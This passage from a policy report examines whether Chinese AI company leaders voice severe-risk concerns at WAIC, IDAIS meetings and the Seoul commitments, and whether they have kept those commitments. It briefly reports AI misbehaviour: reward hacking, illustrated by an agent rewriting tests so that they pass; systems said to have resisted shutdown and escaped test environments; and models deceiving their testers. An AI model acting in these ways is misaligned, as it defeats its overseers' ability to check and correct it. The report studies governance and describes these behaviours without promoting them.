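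The Chinese speakers who did appear spoke quite directly about severe risks. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, listed loss of control, misuse and existential risk from artificial general intelligence. He wanted developers to devote 10% of their AI research and development to safety, much less than the one-third that the IDAIS signatories had requested in Beijing four months earlier. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the higher figure. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.

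A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the forum and cited the Bletchley Declaration. An executive who wanted to discuss extreme risks in public would therefore have had official precedent as early as 2024.

Four of the 26 speakers came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its director, Zhou Bowen, presented his "45-degree law", under which safety should improve at about the same rate as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a developer that followed the law would move up the diagonal. Zhou was the closest to a developer among the speakers because the laboratory trains its own models, but it is state-backed and has no shareholders.

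Concordia AI chose the speakers and may not have invited the developers. The developers' staff could also have discussed safety at one of the other 14 forums that year. Still, a developer's head of safety would most naturally appear at a forum on the safety of frontier models.

### 2025: the MiniMax keynote

Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive of MiniMax, gave a keynote on the opening day of WAIC 2025. In the English transcript that MiniMax (2025) published, he doesn't discuss misuse, loss of control or any other danger from advanced AI. He also doesn't mention the Seoul commitments, which his company had joined less than six months earlier.

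Yan used the word "alignment" in an argument about competition. In safety research, the word means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Yan expected many models to coexist and no company to achieve a monopoly, because developers train their models towards different goals, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination. He also wanted AI to be cheap, and said that artificial general intelligence "must serve the many, not the few". Some governance experts, including a French researcher who spoke at the 2024 forum, consider concentrated power a risk in its own right. Yan was therefore addressing a public concern, though a different one from those in the Seoul text.

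Yan's most interesting remarks for safety were about AI that helps build AI. He said that AI supported or generated more than 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis. "As our models improve, they help us build even better models in return," he said, and he saw no limit to this progress.

Zheng Nanning, the academic who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned the main forum about a similar feedback loop. He argued that once AI runs its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that hurry to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

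These accounts are compatible, because Yan described people still supervising the work, and the Beijing red lines permit self-improvement that humans approve and help with. But he presented the loop only as a gain in efficiency, on the same day that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, warned the conference about AI agents that seek control (Zhang, 2025). The speech shows what Yan chose to say at China's largest AI event, but one speech to a trade audience is weak evidence of what he believes.

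### Who raised safety on the main stage in 2025?

Concordia AI names ten people who discussed safety in the main forum. None worked for any of the nine main Chinese developers, although three had held top posts at Google or Microsoft. One of the three, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that China and the United States should use dialogue to draw red lines in areas such as weapons control and AI that copies itself, according to Song (2025). Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft, thought global governance had to start with talks between the two countries. Andrew Yao said that safety was becoming more important because artificial general intelligence seemed to be arriving faster than people had expected and many commercial uses would follow.

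Sixth Tone (2025) reported that industry leaders wanted developers to prioritize safety, fairness and public benefit alongside innovation as AI entered sensitive areas. One of them, Han Xinyi, chief executive of the payments company Ant Group, said AI services must be "professional, personalized, and automated". These are general product qualities that almost any company at the conference could endorse.

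Tsinghua University's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) records that a forum on AI governance took place at Alibaba's riverside site in Shanghai on 27 July. Lending a venue is probably closer to sponsorship than to speaking, since a company can support a safety event without expressing a view.

WAIC's Global AI Governance Action Plan contained 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, systems for tracing misuse, and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The guidelines would affect every Chinese company that publishes model weights. Concordia AI noted that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that no agency had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

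### The Development and Safety plenary

CnAISDA organised the three-hour plenary on development and safety in 2025. It was the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety. The three main forums in 2024 were about global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers.

None of the nine speakers or participants that Concordia AI names represents a company. The five academics are Hinton, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, the American computer scientist David Patterson, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. The other four, who work for state bodies, are a vice mayor of Shanghai, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, and the heads of the government-affiliated think tanks CAICT and CCID. Concordia AI says that people from industry also took part, so its summary may have missed a company speaker on one of the panels, though a full recording exists.

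The session had no prominent company speaker, which is odd because its most concrete result was a new version of the domestic AI Safety Commitments, and only companies can carry those out. The clearest warning about weapons also came from CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, rather than from any of the developers whose models might cause the problem.

At the other plenary, on scientific frontiers, Zhou Bowen proposed a five-level scale for artificial general intelligence, with safety standards for each level. A fourth-level system would exceed 99% of human experts in many fields and should be able to reflect on its own evolution. His laboratory had also tested 18 leading models for signs that they were approaching or crossing red lines in areas such as cyberattacks, biological risk and deception. A Chinese model developer can therefore discuss severe risks in technical detail at WAIC, in front of a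 vice minister, though this one belongs to the state research system.

### 2026: Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi delivered the keynote on 17 July 2026 to an audience that included foreign heads of state and government, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In the English version quoted by MIRI, he said that with AI advancing so quickly, "we must" constantly refine "measures to forestall loss of control".

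Li Qiang had said at the 2025 conference that humans should always control AI, and "controllability" (可控) is an old theme in Chinese policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, points out that the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is much less ambiguous because it describes the failure itself. Xi had raised the danger in January when discussing future technologies in general with the Politburo, but Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he applied the phrase specifically to AI.

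He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生). Inherent risks would be those that arise within an AI system, so Arcesati sees the term as a possible sign of concern about flaws in how developers design models. But she isn't convinced that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI with the wrong goals. The day before, the Communist Party's top theory journal had published an essay that seemed to favour a broader idea of human control, including preserving human judgement and power.

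*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains conflicting views on how much has changed. Paul Triolo considers Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking, and he heard a leading safety researcher joke that he could have written those parts of the speech himself. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were still mainly concerned with unlawful and politically sensitive content, and he expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support. Graylin may have been right about the regulators' daily work in July. But the national safety framework that TC260 published two months later describes AI systems that resisted shutdown and escaped test environments, which suggests that Triolo had a better sense of where policy was heading.

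Much of Xi's speech was about openness. He renewed China's support for open-source AI and opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). The obvious target was American restrictions on technology exports to China. The speech gave companies two themes to repeat, and openness was the more useful one for their business.

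### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At WAIC 2025, Li Qiang proposed a global body for AI cooperation, but officials gave only general goals and a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Reported members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

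WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation whose main purpose so far is to help developing countries get AI skills and infrastructure. Xi presented it as a milestone and promised 5,000 training opportunities for people from developing countries over five years. Nothing suggests that WAICO will test frontier models or supervise their developers.

WAICO's relationship to the United Nations is less clear. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance had met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Graylin thinks China wants WAICO to set standards and create dependence on Chinese technology before the UN produces anything binding, but that WAICO's actual training and computing programmes would fit well with a fund the UN has proposed.

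WAICO looks more useful to Chinese companies as an export opportunity than as a safety forum, because governments that join may start using their open models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes it as a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference. An employee at the company's booth told Sacks, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" Moonshot said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training, and would be the largest open-source model in the world. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters.

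Xi's speech had supported open models and called for measures against loss of control. The launch made a practical problem with this easier to see, because nobody can recall open weights after release. Neither Ng and Chan nor DigiChina's contributors mention any statement by Moonshot about safety at the launch, though a technical report or model documentation might say a great deal about it.

Schaefer expected the government to resolve some of this tension with more tests before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. If companies interpreted the speech the same way, they would have taken "loss of control" mainly as notice of future regulation. A sensible response would be to prepare for the rules, which they could easily do without saying anything on stage.

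### What company leaders told Yicai

Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reports that domestic and foreign companies responded positively to the speech and praised China's progress. A Chinese state newspaper would be very unlikely to report a negative response, so what individual executives said is more useful.

*Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026), an article for the news service Yicai, collects remarks from nearly 30 Chinese and foreign business leaders on the conference's opening day. The Chinese participants' most common subjects included robots and industrial uses of AI. The article doesn't report anyone using the phrase "loss of control" or mentioning biological weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks or models that deceive their testers.

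Zhipu, the only one of the nine main developers in the article, said that competition in AI is not a zero-sum game and that true security comes from openness rather than isolation. Peng and colleagues attribute the remark to the company and don't name an executive. The original Chinese probably used *anquan*, which can also mean safety, but the contrast with isolation makes it sound like an argument about trade and geopolitics. The remark closely matches Xi's complaint about the overuse of national security and has little to do with his warning about AI.

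The statement is also much less specific than the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had signed, or the superintelligence statement, which its chief executive had signed. At WAIC, the company described its approach as open-source, trustworthy, inclusive and beneficial to society. The format may explain some of the difference, since a short quotation in a business article leaves little room for thresholds.

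Tony Li, the founder of Keenon Robotics, which makes machines for indoor delivery and cleaning, made the most concrete safety proposal. He wanted WAICO to provide a framework for assessing the safety of humanoid robots, and China to develop standards that robots would have to meet for use in different settings. Li openly linked the standards to commercial advantage, since China could use its early lead in robotics to take a leading role in writing global rules. His proposal addresses the real hazard of a humanoid robot falling on someone better than general praise for responsible AI would. But it concerns robots' physical safety around people, which is far from the loss of control that Xi had mentioned.

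The other remarks on governance were brief. Intsig, a text-recognition company, spoke of "compliance for win-win" as it expands abroad, and the head of the communications firm Cloopen wanted companies from different countries to create governance rules together. Yang Zaifei of Haizhi Technology urged the industry to prioritise the ability to "master and steer" large language models. Yang was talking about economic productivity, though the remark might sound like a response to Xi.

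On this evidence, company leaders adopted Xi's language about openness and cooperation but not his language about loss of control. But Yicai gathered the remarks within hours of the speech, and some executives may have prepared theirs before they knew what he would say. Companies could have begun mentioning loss of control in their statements later in the summer.

News from the rest of the conference is similar. China Daily quotes two company speakers from the main forum, both from chip businesses, who wanted closer cooperation within the industry. The press release *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (WBOC, 2026) reports that Bengio proposed mandatory safety verification, while corporate speakers presented uses of AI in medicine, manufacturing and infrastructure. On the exhibition floor, MiniMax demonstrated its M3 model with partners that make robotic dogs and smart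 glasses, according to Jiemian News' *Inside WAIC 2026* (2026), and Alibaba and Tencent promoted AI agents for offices.

### How much of the safety talk comes from companies?

Very little of the documented safety talk at WAIC comes from Chinese developers. No developer appears among the named speakers at Concordia AI's 2024 forum or the 2025 safety plenary. Concordia AI ran another safety forum in 2026 and listed five speakers in the headline of its summary: Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open weights and self-improving AI, both of which directly concern companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax.

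These are only some of the speeches at WAIC, which has more than a thousand speakers a year. Neither Concordia AI's accounts nor the Yicai article quotes an executive from StepFun, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent or SenseTime on risk, but that doesn't mean these five companies have said nothing about safety in three years. The English-language press might not cover a talk by an Alibaba security engineer in a side room, for example.

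Triolo's account also suggests that developers are more involved than the lists of speakers indicate. In 2026, he saw "major frontier AI developers" appear with safety institutes and standards bodies in workshops, policy discussions and international dialogues. He doesn't identify the companies or report what they said. (Graylin's own conclusion from the conference was that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation.)

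The safety topics discussed are moving closer to the companies' own work. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, noticed more concern in 2026 about cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* reported that attention was shifting from harmful text to agents that act on their own. At smaller forums, Sacks heard people discuss whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. A company that sells agents to offices will have to answer such questions for its customers, so it has a commercial reason to join these discussions that it may not have for debates about human extinction.

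For now, the people who speak most about severe risks at WAIC have limited power over the companies that could cause them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built perhaps China's most capable system for evaluating models, but Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that a bad test result would automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

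## Do company representatives voice safety views in these forums that they do not voice at home?

Zhang Peng of Zhipu is the only executive with enough on record to compare what he says at home and abroad; for almost all the others, one side is missing. He has signed much stronger warnings about AI than his reported remarks to Chinese journalists and at Zhipu's own events. But he signed one of those warnings in Beijing, and his own remarks for the Seoul summit were as mild as those he made at home. The bigger gap seems to be between what executives sign and what they say, both in China and abroad.

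### What would count as a difference

"Home" and "abroad" are too crude for events such as WAIC, so four settings need separate treatment:

- Chinese media and company events, such as newspaper interviews and product launches.
- Forums in China with foreign guests, mainly WAIC and the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai.
- Closed meetings, from which outsiders get a summary at best.
- Forums abroad, including the summits, the IDAIS meetings in Oxford, Venice and London, and open letters that foreign groups organise.

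A difference in content would be the most serious finding. For example, an executive might tell foreign scientists that today's models can deceive their testers, then deny it to a Chinese newspaper or repeatedly avoid the subject when an interviewer raises it. A difference in strength would be less serious. In that case, the executive would discuss the same danger in both places but support a ban in one and "responsible development" in the other.

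Often the only difference is the topic, because someone who launches a chatbot talks about the chatbot. Alibaba's public decisions on *anquan* can have little to do with the IDAIS agenda. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that Alibaba barred its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. We can infer something about Alibaba's view of American software from that ban, but nothing about its view of loss of control.

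A fair test would compare statements by the same person about the same risk, made at about the same time and in the same form. In most of the evidence, the form differs. Nearly all the strong statements linked to Chinese executives are group-written texts that they signed, while most of the domestic material is speech. People sign statements that they would never have worded that way themselves. An executive who signs a warning in one city and talks about products in another may appear to tailor their views to the audience when only the format has changed.

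Two Chinese academics, a useful benchmark for company representatives, have expressed fairly similar safety views abroad and at home. Andrew Yao signed all five IDAIS statements and gave a similar warning on stage at WAIC in 2024. Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and MIRI cites the text of his remarks from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

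MIRI's July 2026 memo collects Chinese statements of concern about AI, and everyone it quotes is an official or an academic. A striking warning from the head of a Chinese developer would have suited the memo's purpose. The memo isn't exhaustive, since it also omits Zhang Peng's signatures, but the absence of executives fits the pattern that they rarely warn about severe risks in their own words.

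### Zhang Peng

| Date | Setting | What he signed or said | Whose words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | IDAIS meeting in Beijing | Signed the five red lines | A group's |
| May 2024 | British announcement of the Seoul commitments | Called safety a "crucial responsibility" | His own |
| July 2025 | Interview with Global Times, in Chinese | Explained why Zhipu was opening its flagship model | His own |
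| September 2025 | Zhipu's launch of GLM-4.6 in Beijing | Called superintelligence too vague to date | His own |
| October 2025 or later | American open letter | Supported a ban on developing superintelligence for now | The organisers' |

The last two rows are the closest match in subject. Zhang discussed superintelligence at the launch on 30 September, just after Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted it would arrive by the end of the decade. Business Day's *China AI start-up downplays artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports Zhang's view that it might be available by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. He thought the concept was too vague for a specific timeline. "People reach different conclusions when discussing this issue," he said.

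The superintelligence statement came out the next month. The Future of Life Institute doesn't give the date on which Zhang signed it.

The two positions are compatible, since one concerns timing and the other a ban. Someone can distrust every forecast of superintelligence and still want nobody to build it before scientists know how to control it. It is also fairly easy to support a ban on something you expect to arrive only in part. Still, a reader of the *Business Day* article would hardly guess that Zhang was about to back a ban. Zhang's positions on the same subject differ in strength, probably within a short time.

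Geography doesn't explain the difference very well. Zhang signed the red lines in Beijing, eighteen months before the launch, and his quotation for the British government named no particular danger. So one of his mildest statements and one of his strongest were for foreign audiences, and one of his strongest was made at a meeting in China. His remarks at the launch also reached newspaper readers in South Africa, so it wasn't a purely domestic occasion.

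He talks about safety less in his interviews with Chinese media than their number might suggest. On 28 July 2025, during WAIC, he explained to Global Times why Zhipu was releasing its flagship model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. He said Zhipu had been one of the first Chinese companies to open its large models, and that companies such as Apple and OpenAI had downloaded a version it released in 2022. He called open source an important direction for academic research and for national strategy. He also hoped the timing of the release would lead industry and academia to rethink the prospects for artificial general intelligence.

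Given Zhipu's Seoul promise, an obvious question about such a release is whether the company first checked the model against thresholds for severe risk. Zhang didn't address this when giving reasons for opening the model. But Zhang was answering a journalist who had asked why the company was giving away its best model, so the omission reflects only a difference in topic.

The same caution applies to Zhang's long conversation with the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment platform. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* describes its subjects as the evolution of AI, the boundaries of its applications and Zhipu's business model. Zhang said that the main bottleneck in AI changes over time, and that people once expected better algorithms to lead directly to artificial general intelligence but later worried that the internet would run out of usable data. An interview for investors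 is unlikely to reveal views on catastrophe, although "boundaries" could cover risk as well as commercial limits.

Zhipu's listing documents would be a better comparison and could change the verdict on Zhang. A company that sells shares has to tell investors what might go wrong, so loss of control could appear there as a business risk even if Zhang never mentions it in interviews. The gap between his signatures and his company's domestic statements shrinks if the documents cover it seriously, but looks more deliberate if they cover only content rules, privacy and competition. Lawyers write much of any prospectus, though, so it would be evidence about Zhipu more than about Zhang's opinions.

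### Tang Jie

Tang Jie's record abroad contains the kind of difference one might expect between home and abroad. He signed the Venice statement, a strong text, in September 2024, but his Paris talk five months later was mild, and its summary mentions no severe risks. Both audiences included foreign experts who worry about those risks, so Tang had no more need to protect himself from a domestic audience in one place than in the other.

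Tang appeared as an academic in Paris, but the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists him as "Founder" of "Z.ai, GLM, ChatGLM" and doesn't mention his university. He was among the letter's initial signatories, which makes it harder to argue that he keeps his safety views strictly separate from the company. But organisers often write such entries, and Tang may not have given the wording much thought.

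Tang's domestic statements are harder to judge. Xiao Qian wrote in August 2026 that Tang and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had both recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasised long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. The emphasis on safety evaluation is closer to the Venice statement than anything in the summary of Tang's Paris talk. If Tang was speaking to a Chinese audience, his public position at home has moved towards what he signed abroad.

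But Xiao doesn't quote either man or say where they spoke. She was also trying to persuade American readers of *Foreign Policy* that the two countries were converging on AI safety, which gave her a reason to describe the remarks generously. Her summary is enough to show that Tang does talk about safety, but not to compare his warnings in different settings.

### Li Hang and Zhu Yibo

Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun each signed one relevant document, Li in Beijing and Zhu in Shanghai. Neither is among the named speakers at the foreign summits, the CnAISDA launch or the documented safety sessions at WAIC.

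The company representatives endorsed this strong language without waiting for a meeting in Europe, which is evidence against the idea that they are simply more candid abroad. Zhu signed alongside the two officials from CAICT, so he was willing to let them see that he had signed, whatever worries he may have had about his reputation in Beijing.

But this tells us about only a single act by each man. Li's signature alone doesn't show whether he speaks differently at home. If he had repeatedly avoided the subject in interviews with Chinese technology media, that would be a meaningful difference, whereas repeating the warnings to ByteDance's researchers would suggest consistency.

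### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is not known to have signed any international safety statement, and the company hasn't signed the Seoul commitments, so there is almost nothing from abroad to compare with his statements in China. DeepSeek did sign the domestic commitments, so on corporate promises, at least, it has been more forthcoming at home.

Xiao's description of Liang's recent remarks supports the same conclusion, with the same reservations as her account of Tang. In the English version of her article, she wrote that China's "frontier AI community" was becoming more willing to engage publicly with governance. The Chinese translation on Tsinghua's website instead refers to 前沿人工智能企业, "frontier AI companies". The Chinese phrase would support a stronger claim about executives, but the editors offer the translation only for reference, so the English should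 probably take precedence.

Engineering work also provides some evidence. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. This is a small, fairly manageable problem related to the one the Shanghai signatories feared, in which systems work around their makers' intentions. A developer can deal with reward hacking and describe how without using the phrase "loss of control", so a search only for warnings about catastrophe will miss that kind of safety view.

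DeepSeek's staff might also discuss risk at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a state-backed annual event. Like WAIC, it is held in China and has foreign guests. Even a very gloomy speech there could therefore show that DeepSeek's researchers speak more freely than Liang does, but not that the company saves its worries for audiences abroad.

### What the companies signed

Corporate texts allow a cleaner comparison because Zhipu and MiniMax signed both the Seoul commitments and the domestic ones. The Seoul commitments are clearly stronger because they include a promise to stop, which the domestic ones lack. MiniMax signed the two only about six weeks apart.

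It is less clear that the companies caused this difference, since they accepted texts that others presented to them. There is no evidence that either company volunteered a stopping rule to foreigners while lobbying CAICT to leave it out, which would show the company itself taking different positions.

The July 2025 revision brought the domestic text closer in subject to the international one, and CAICT described the changes as a sign that Chinese industry was ready to work with the rest of the world. The domestic text still lacks the promise to stop, so it remains weaker.

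Executives' speeches don't show the same contrast as the two texts. Yan Junjie of MiniMax did not name any danger from advanced AI in his speech at WAIC in 2025, but there is no known speech of his abroad to compare it with. Zhang's quoted statement for Seoul focused only slightly more on safety than Zhipu's remarks at WAIC in 2026.

The other five developers that signed either set of commitments as companies made their promises only at home.

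### Where people signed

The table shows the number of personal signatures at IDAIS by place, based on the signatory lists IDAIS published. It again separates RealAI from the developers.

| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese institutions | From developers | From RealAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 or 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
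| London, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

(The Venice total depends on Zhang Ya-Qin, whose personal profile has him as a signatory although the meeting's own list does not.)

The two meetings in China produced five company signatures, while the Oxford and Venice meetings together produced one. Without RealAI, the counts are three and one. If Chinese executives felt free to express concern only outside China, the meetings abroad should have produced more signatures than the meetings in China.

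But more people from Chinese institutions signed in China overall. Developers account for three of the 28 such signatures in Beijing and Shanghai, or about 11%, and one of the 15 or 16 in Oxford and Venice, or 6 to 7%. One more developer in Venice would have made the share higher abroad than in China. With numbers this small, the count can weaken the theory that executives speak more candidly abroad, but it can't establish that they prefer to speak at home.

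The London signatures could also change this comparison, because Tsinghua University's reports name only four of the signatories. Three developer signatures there would bring the total abroad to four, more than in China, while none would slightly strengthen the existing pattern.

Who takes part depends at least as much on invitations as on willingness. The Beijing Academy of AI helped host the 2024 meeting in its own city, where it would have known the local executives and they could attend without a long flight. Nobody has published a list of people who declined. Kai-Fu Lee heard the red lines in Beijing and did not sign them, but the text was already finished and the organisers may not have asked him to.

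### The Chinese versions

IDAIS published Chinese versions of all four earlier statements, and the London declaration is available in Chinese on Tsinghua's website. The IDAIS website lists Zhang Peng, Li Hang and Zhu Yibo by name in both Chinese characters and English, so these executives were probably not trying to keep the warnings from readers in China.

The translators don't consistently soften the warnings either. In English, the London signatories say some damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks "is now likely". The Chinese version published by Tsinghua University is somewhat stronger, calling it 已难以避免 ("already hard to avoid").

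The IDAIS website introduces the Shanghai statement slightly differently in English and Chinese. The English sentence warns of AI systems that already undermine their creators' control, while the Chinese sentence beside it is about ensuring alignment and human control for the sake of human wellbeing. This difference may be an accident of web design, and the full statement is also available in Chinese. For the Beijing statement, the website displays the same sentence about averting a catastrophe in both languages.

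Many people in China may not have noticed these warnings, even though they were published in Chinese. A document on the website of a foreign non-profit or a university institute will reach far fewer Chinese readers than an interview in a national newspaper. An executive could rely on that obscurity and still truthfully say he had hidden nothing. But the translations do show that the signatories weren't addressing the warnings only to foreigners.

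### What laboratories said in private

Xiao argues that Chinese and American experts need safe places to talk, because taking part could otherwise expose them and their companies to unexpected political, regulatory or reputational trouble. If she is right, executives might express fears in private that they wouldn't express in any public setting.

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society came away from private talks around WAIC 2026 with nearly the opposite impression. In his section of the report from the conference, he writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. He writes that loss of control is "largely absent from lab priorities", although it is getting more attention at some safety institutions, and that there is comparatively little interest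 in chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

He also heard that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. This helps explain the low priority. A developer that pictures a very capable office worker will worry about whether it makes mistakes or says something illegal, whereas the superintelligence statement that Zhang signed concerns AI far more capable than a human worker.

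Several people told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would give Chinese laboratories more computing power, because developers who are short of resources are more likely to cut corners on testing. Chinese companies have a particular reason to express this safety view to Americans, since only Washington can relax American export controls. Testing may well suffer when chips are scarce, but a company that wanted more chips would say the same thing, and the argument is little evidence of how the company would use them.

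Graylin's account has serious limits as evidence about what companies think:

- It comes from one observer over a short period, and he doesn't name the speakers or their employers. Nobody can tell whether he spoke to Zhipu, where two senior people have signed warnings, or to companies whose leaders have signed none.
- Some of his information on safety came from contacts close to the regulators. He doesn't say whether laboratory staff told him directly that loss of control was a low priority or whether others described them that way.
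- Laboratory staff may have avoided frightening subjects with an American they didn't know well. A private conversation isn't automatically an honest one.
- A priority is different from a belief. A researcher may take loss of control very seriously and still work for a company that spends its money on other things.

One of Graylin's examples shows how hard such remarks are to interpret. Laboratory leaders told him that they were under no government pressure to stop releasing open models. In the same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering export controls on advanced models and had met major technology companies about restricting foreign access. Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not have known about the plan, that the government might have been divided, or that the restriction might be narrower than a general turn to closed models. Concordia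 AI's October coverage of the new controls, with "not the end of open weight" in its headline, best fits the last explanation. The leaders may therefore have told Graylin the truth but omitted most of what he wanted to know.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought Chinese views on safety had changed greatly since 2025. His examples are mostly research institutes and standards bodies, so he and Graylin could both be right. The institutes may be paying much more attention to loss of control while product companies wait to see what the rules require.

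If Graylin's description is broadly accurate, developers' staff show less concern about safety in private than some of their leaders have endorsed in public. That makes it harder to treat executives' signatures as a guide to what their companies do. If the companies had hidden safety fears, we would expect their staff to show more concern in private than their leaders do in public.

### Verdicts by person and company

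"Difference found" in this table means that a statement for a foreign or international audience is stronger than a comparable one made at home. It doesn't mean that anyone was insincere.

| Person or company | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng | Difference found, in strength | He signed a call to ban superintelligence for now, but played down the subject at a launch in Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Too little to tell | His domestic remarks are known only from a brief summary; abroad, his talk was much milder than his signatures |
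| Li Hang | Too little to tell | One signature, in Beijing |
| Zhu Yibo | Too little to tell | One signature, in Shanghai |
| Liang Wenfeng | Too little to tell | No known statement abroad |
| Yan Junjie | Too little to tell | One keynote in China and no comparable speech abroad |
| Zhipu | Difference found, in strength | It promised abroad to stop if safeguards failed, but made no such promise at home |
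| MiniMax | Difference found, in strength | The same two texts as Zhipu |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | Too little to tell | Corporate safety promises at home only |
| Moonshot, StepFun | Too little to tell | No corporate signature on either set of commitments |

Nobody in the table gets "no difference found". That verdict is the hardest to support because it requires a good number of statements on severe risk in both settings, and Chinese executives have made very few in either. Yao and Yi Zeng would come close, but they don't run companies.

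The conclusion about Zhang is also less certain than those about Zhipu and MiniMax. Readers can compare the two corporate texts and see that one contains a promise to stop. The conclusion about Zhang depends on a short news report about a product launch, and one frank interview in Chinese about why he signed the superintelligence statement would be enough to overturn it.

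## Have the companies done what they signed?

Outsiders mostly can't confirm that the companies have kept their commitments. By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Zhipu had not published the kind of safety framework it promised at Seoul. Outside reviewers examined models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba that summer, but the companies have released almost nothing about whether those models could escape human control or help people build weapons. The evidence on safety teams is better, at least for Zhipu and Alibaba. Chinese regulators may receive test results that the public never sees, but the rules governing those tests deal mostly with risks other than weapons and loss of control.

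### Publishing a safety framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because the document is either public or it isn't. Zhipu's was due at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists no framework from the company. The institute probably didn't overlook one, since Zhipu answered its survey and could have pointed it out.

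Zhipu may have published something since then. A safety framework would normally explain a decision like Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company was responding to a worrying test result, a request from regulators or a shortage of computing power.

Less is known about MiniMax and 01.AI, neither of which had published a framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute doesn't cover them, because it chooses companies largely by how their models rank on Arena, a public leaderboard.

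DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised a framework, since the domestic commitments don't require one. The institute still marks them down for not having one. That is reasonable in an assessment of safety practice, but it doesn't mean either company broke a commitment.

### Testing for severe risks

Zhipu promised at Seoul to assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model. In the domestic commitments, all three companies promised to have a red team attack each model before release. The Future of Life Institute checked one recent model from each company for published tests on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that carries out AI research, models scheming against their operators, and manipulation of people.

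| Company and model | Published tests for severe risks | Outside safety testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | None with details; one cyber benchmark score outside any risk assessment | None, according to Zhipu |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | No public mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | No public mention |

According to the institute, Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. Zhipu therefore seems to have tested the model, but it published no details of those evaluations. They could have included questions about dangerous viruses, or checked only for unlawful and offensive answers.

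Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. It did not say how dangerous it considered the result, or what score would have made it hold the model back. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 as part of a cyber risk assessment, alongside outside testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, and then gave an overall judgement of the model's hacking ability.

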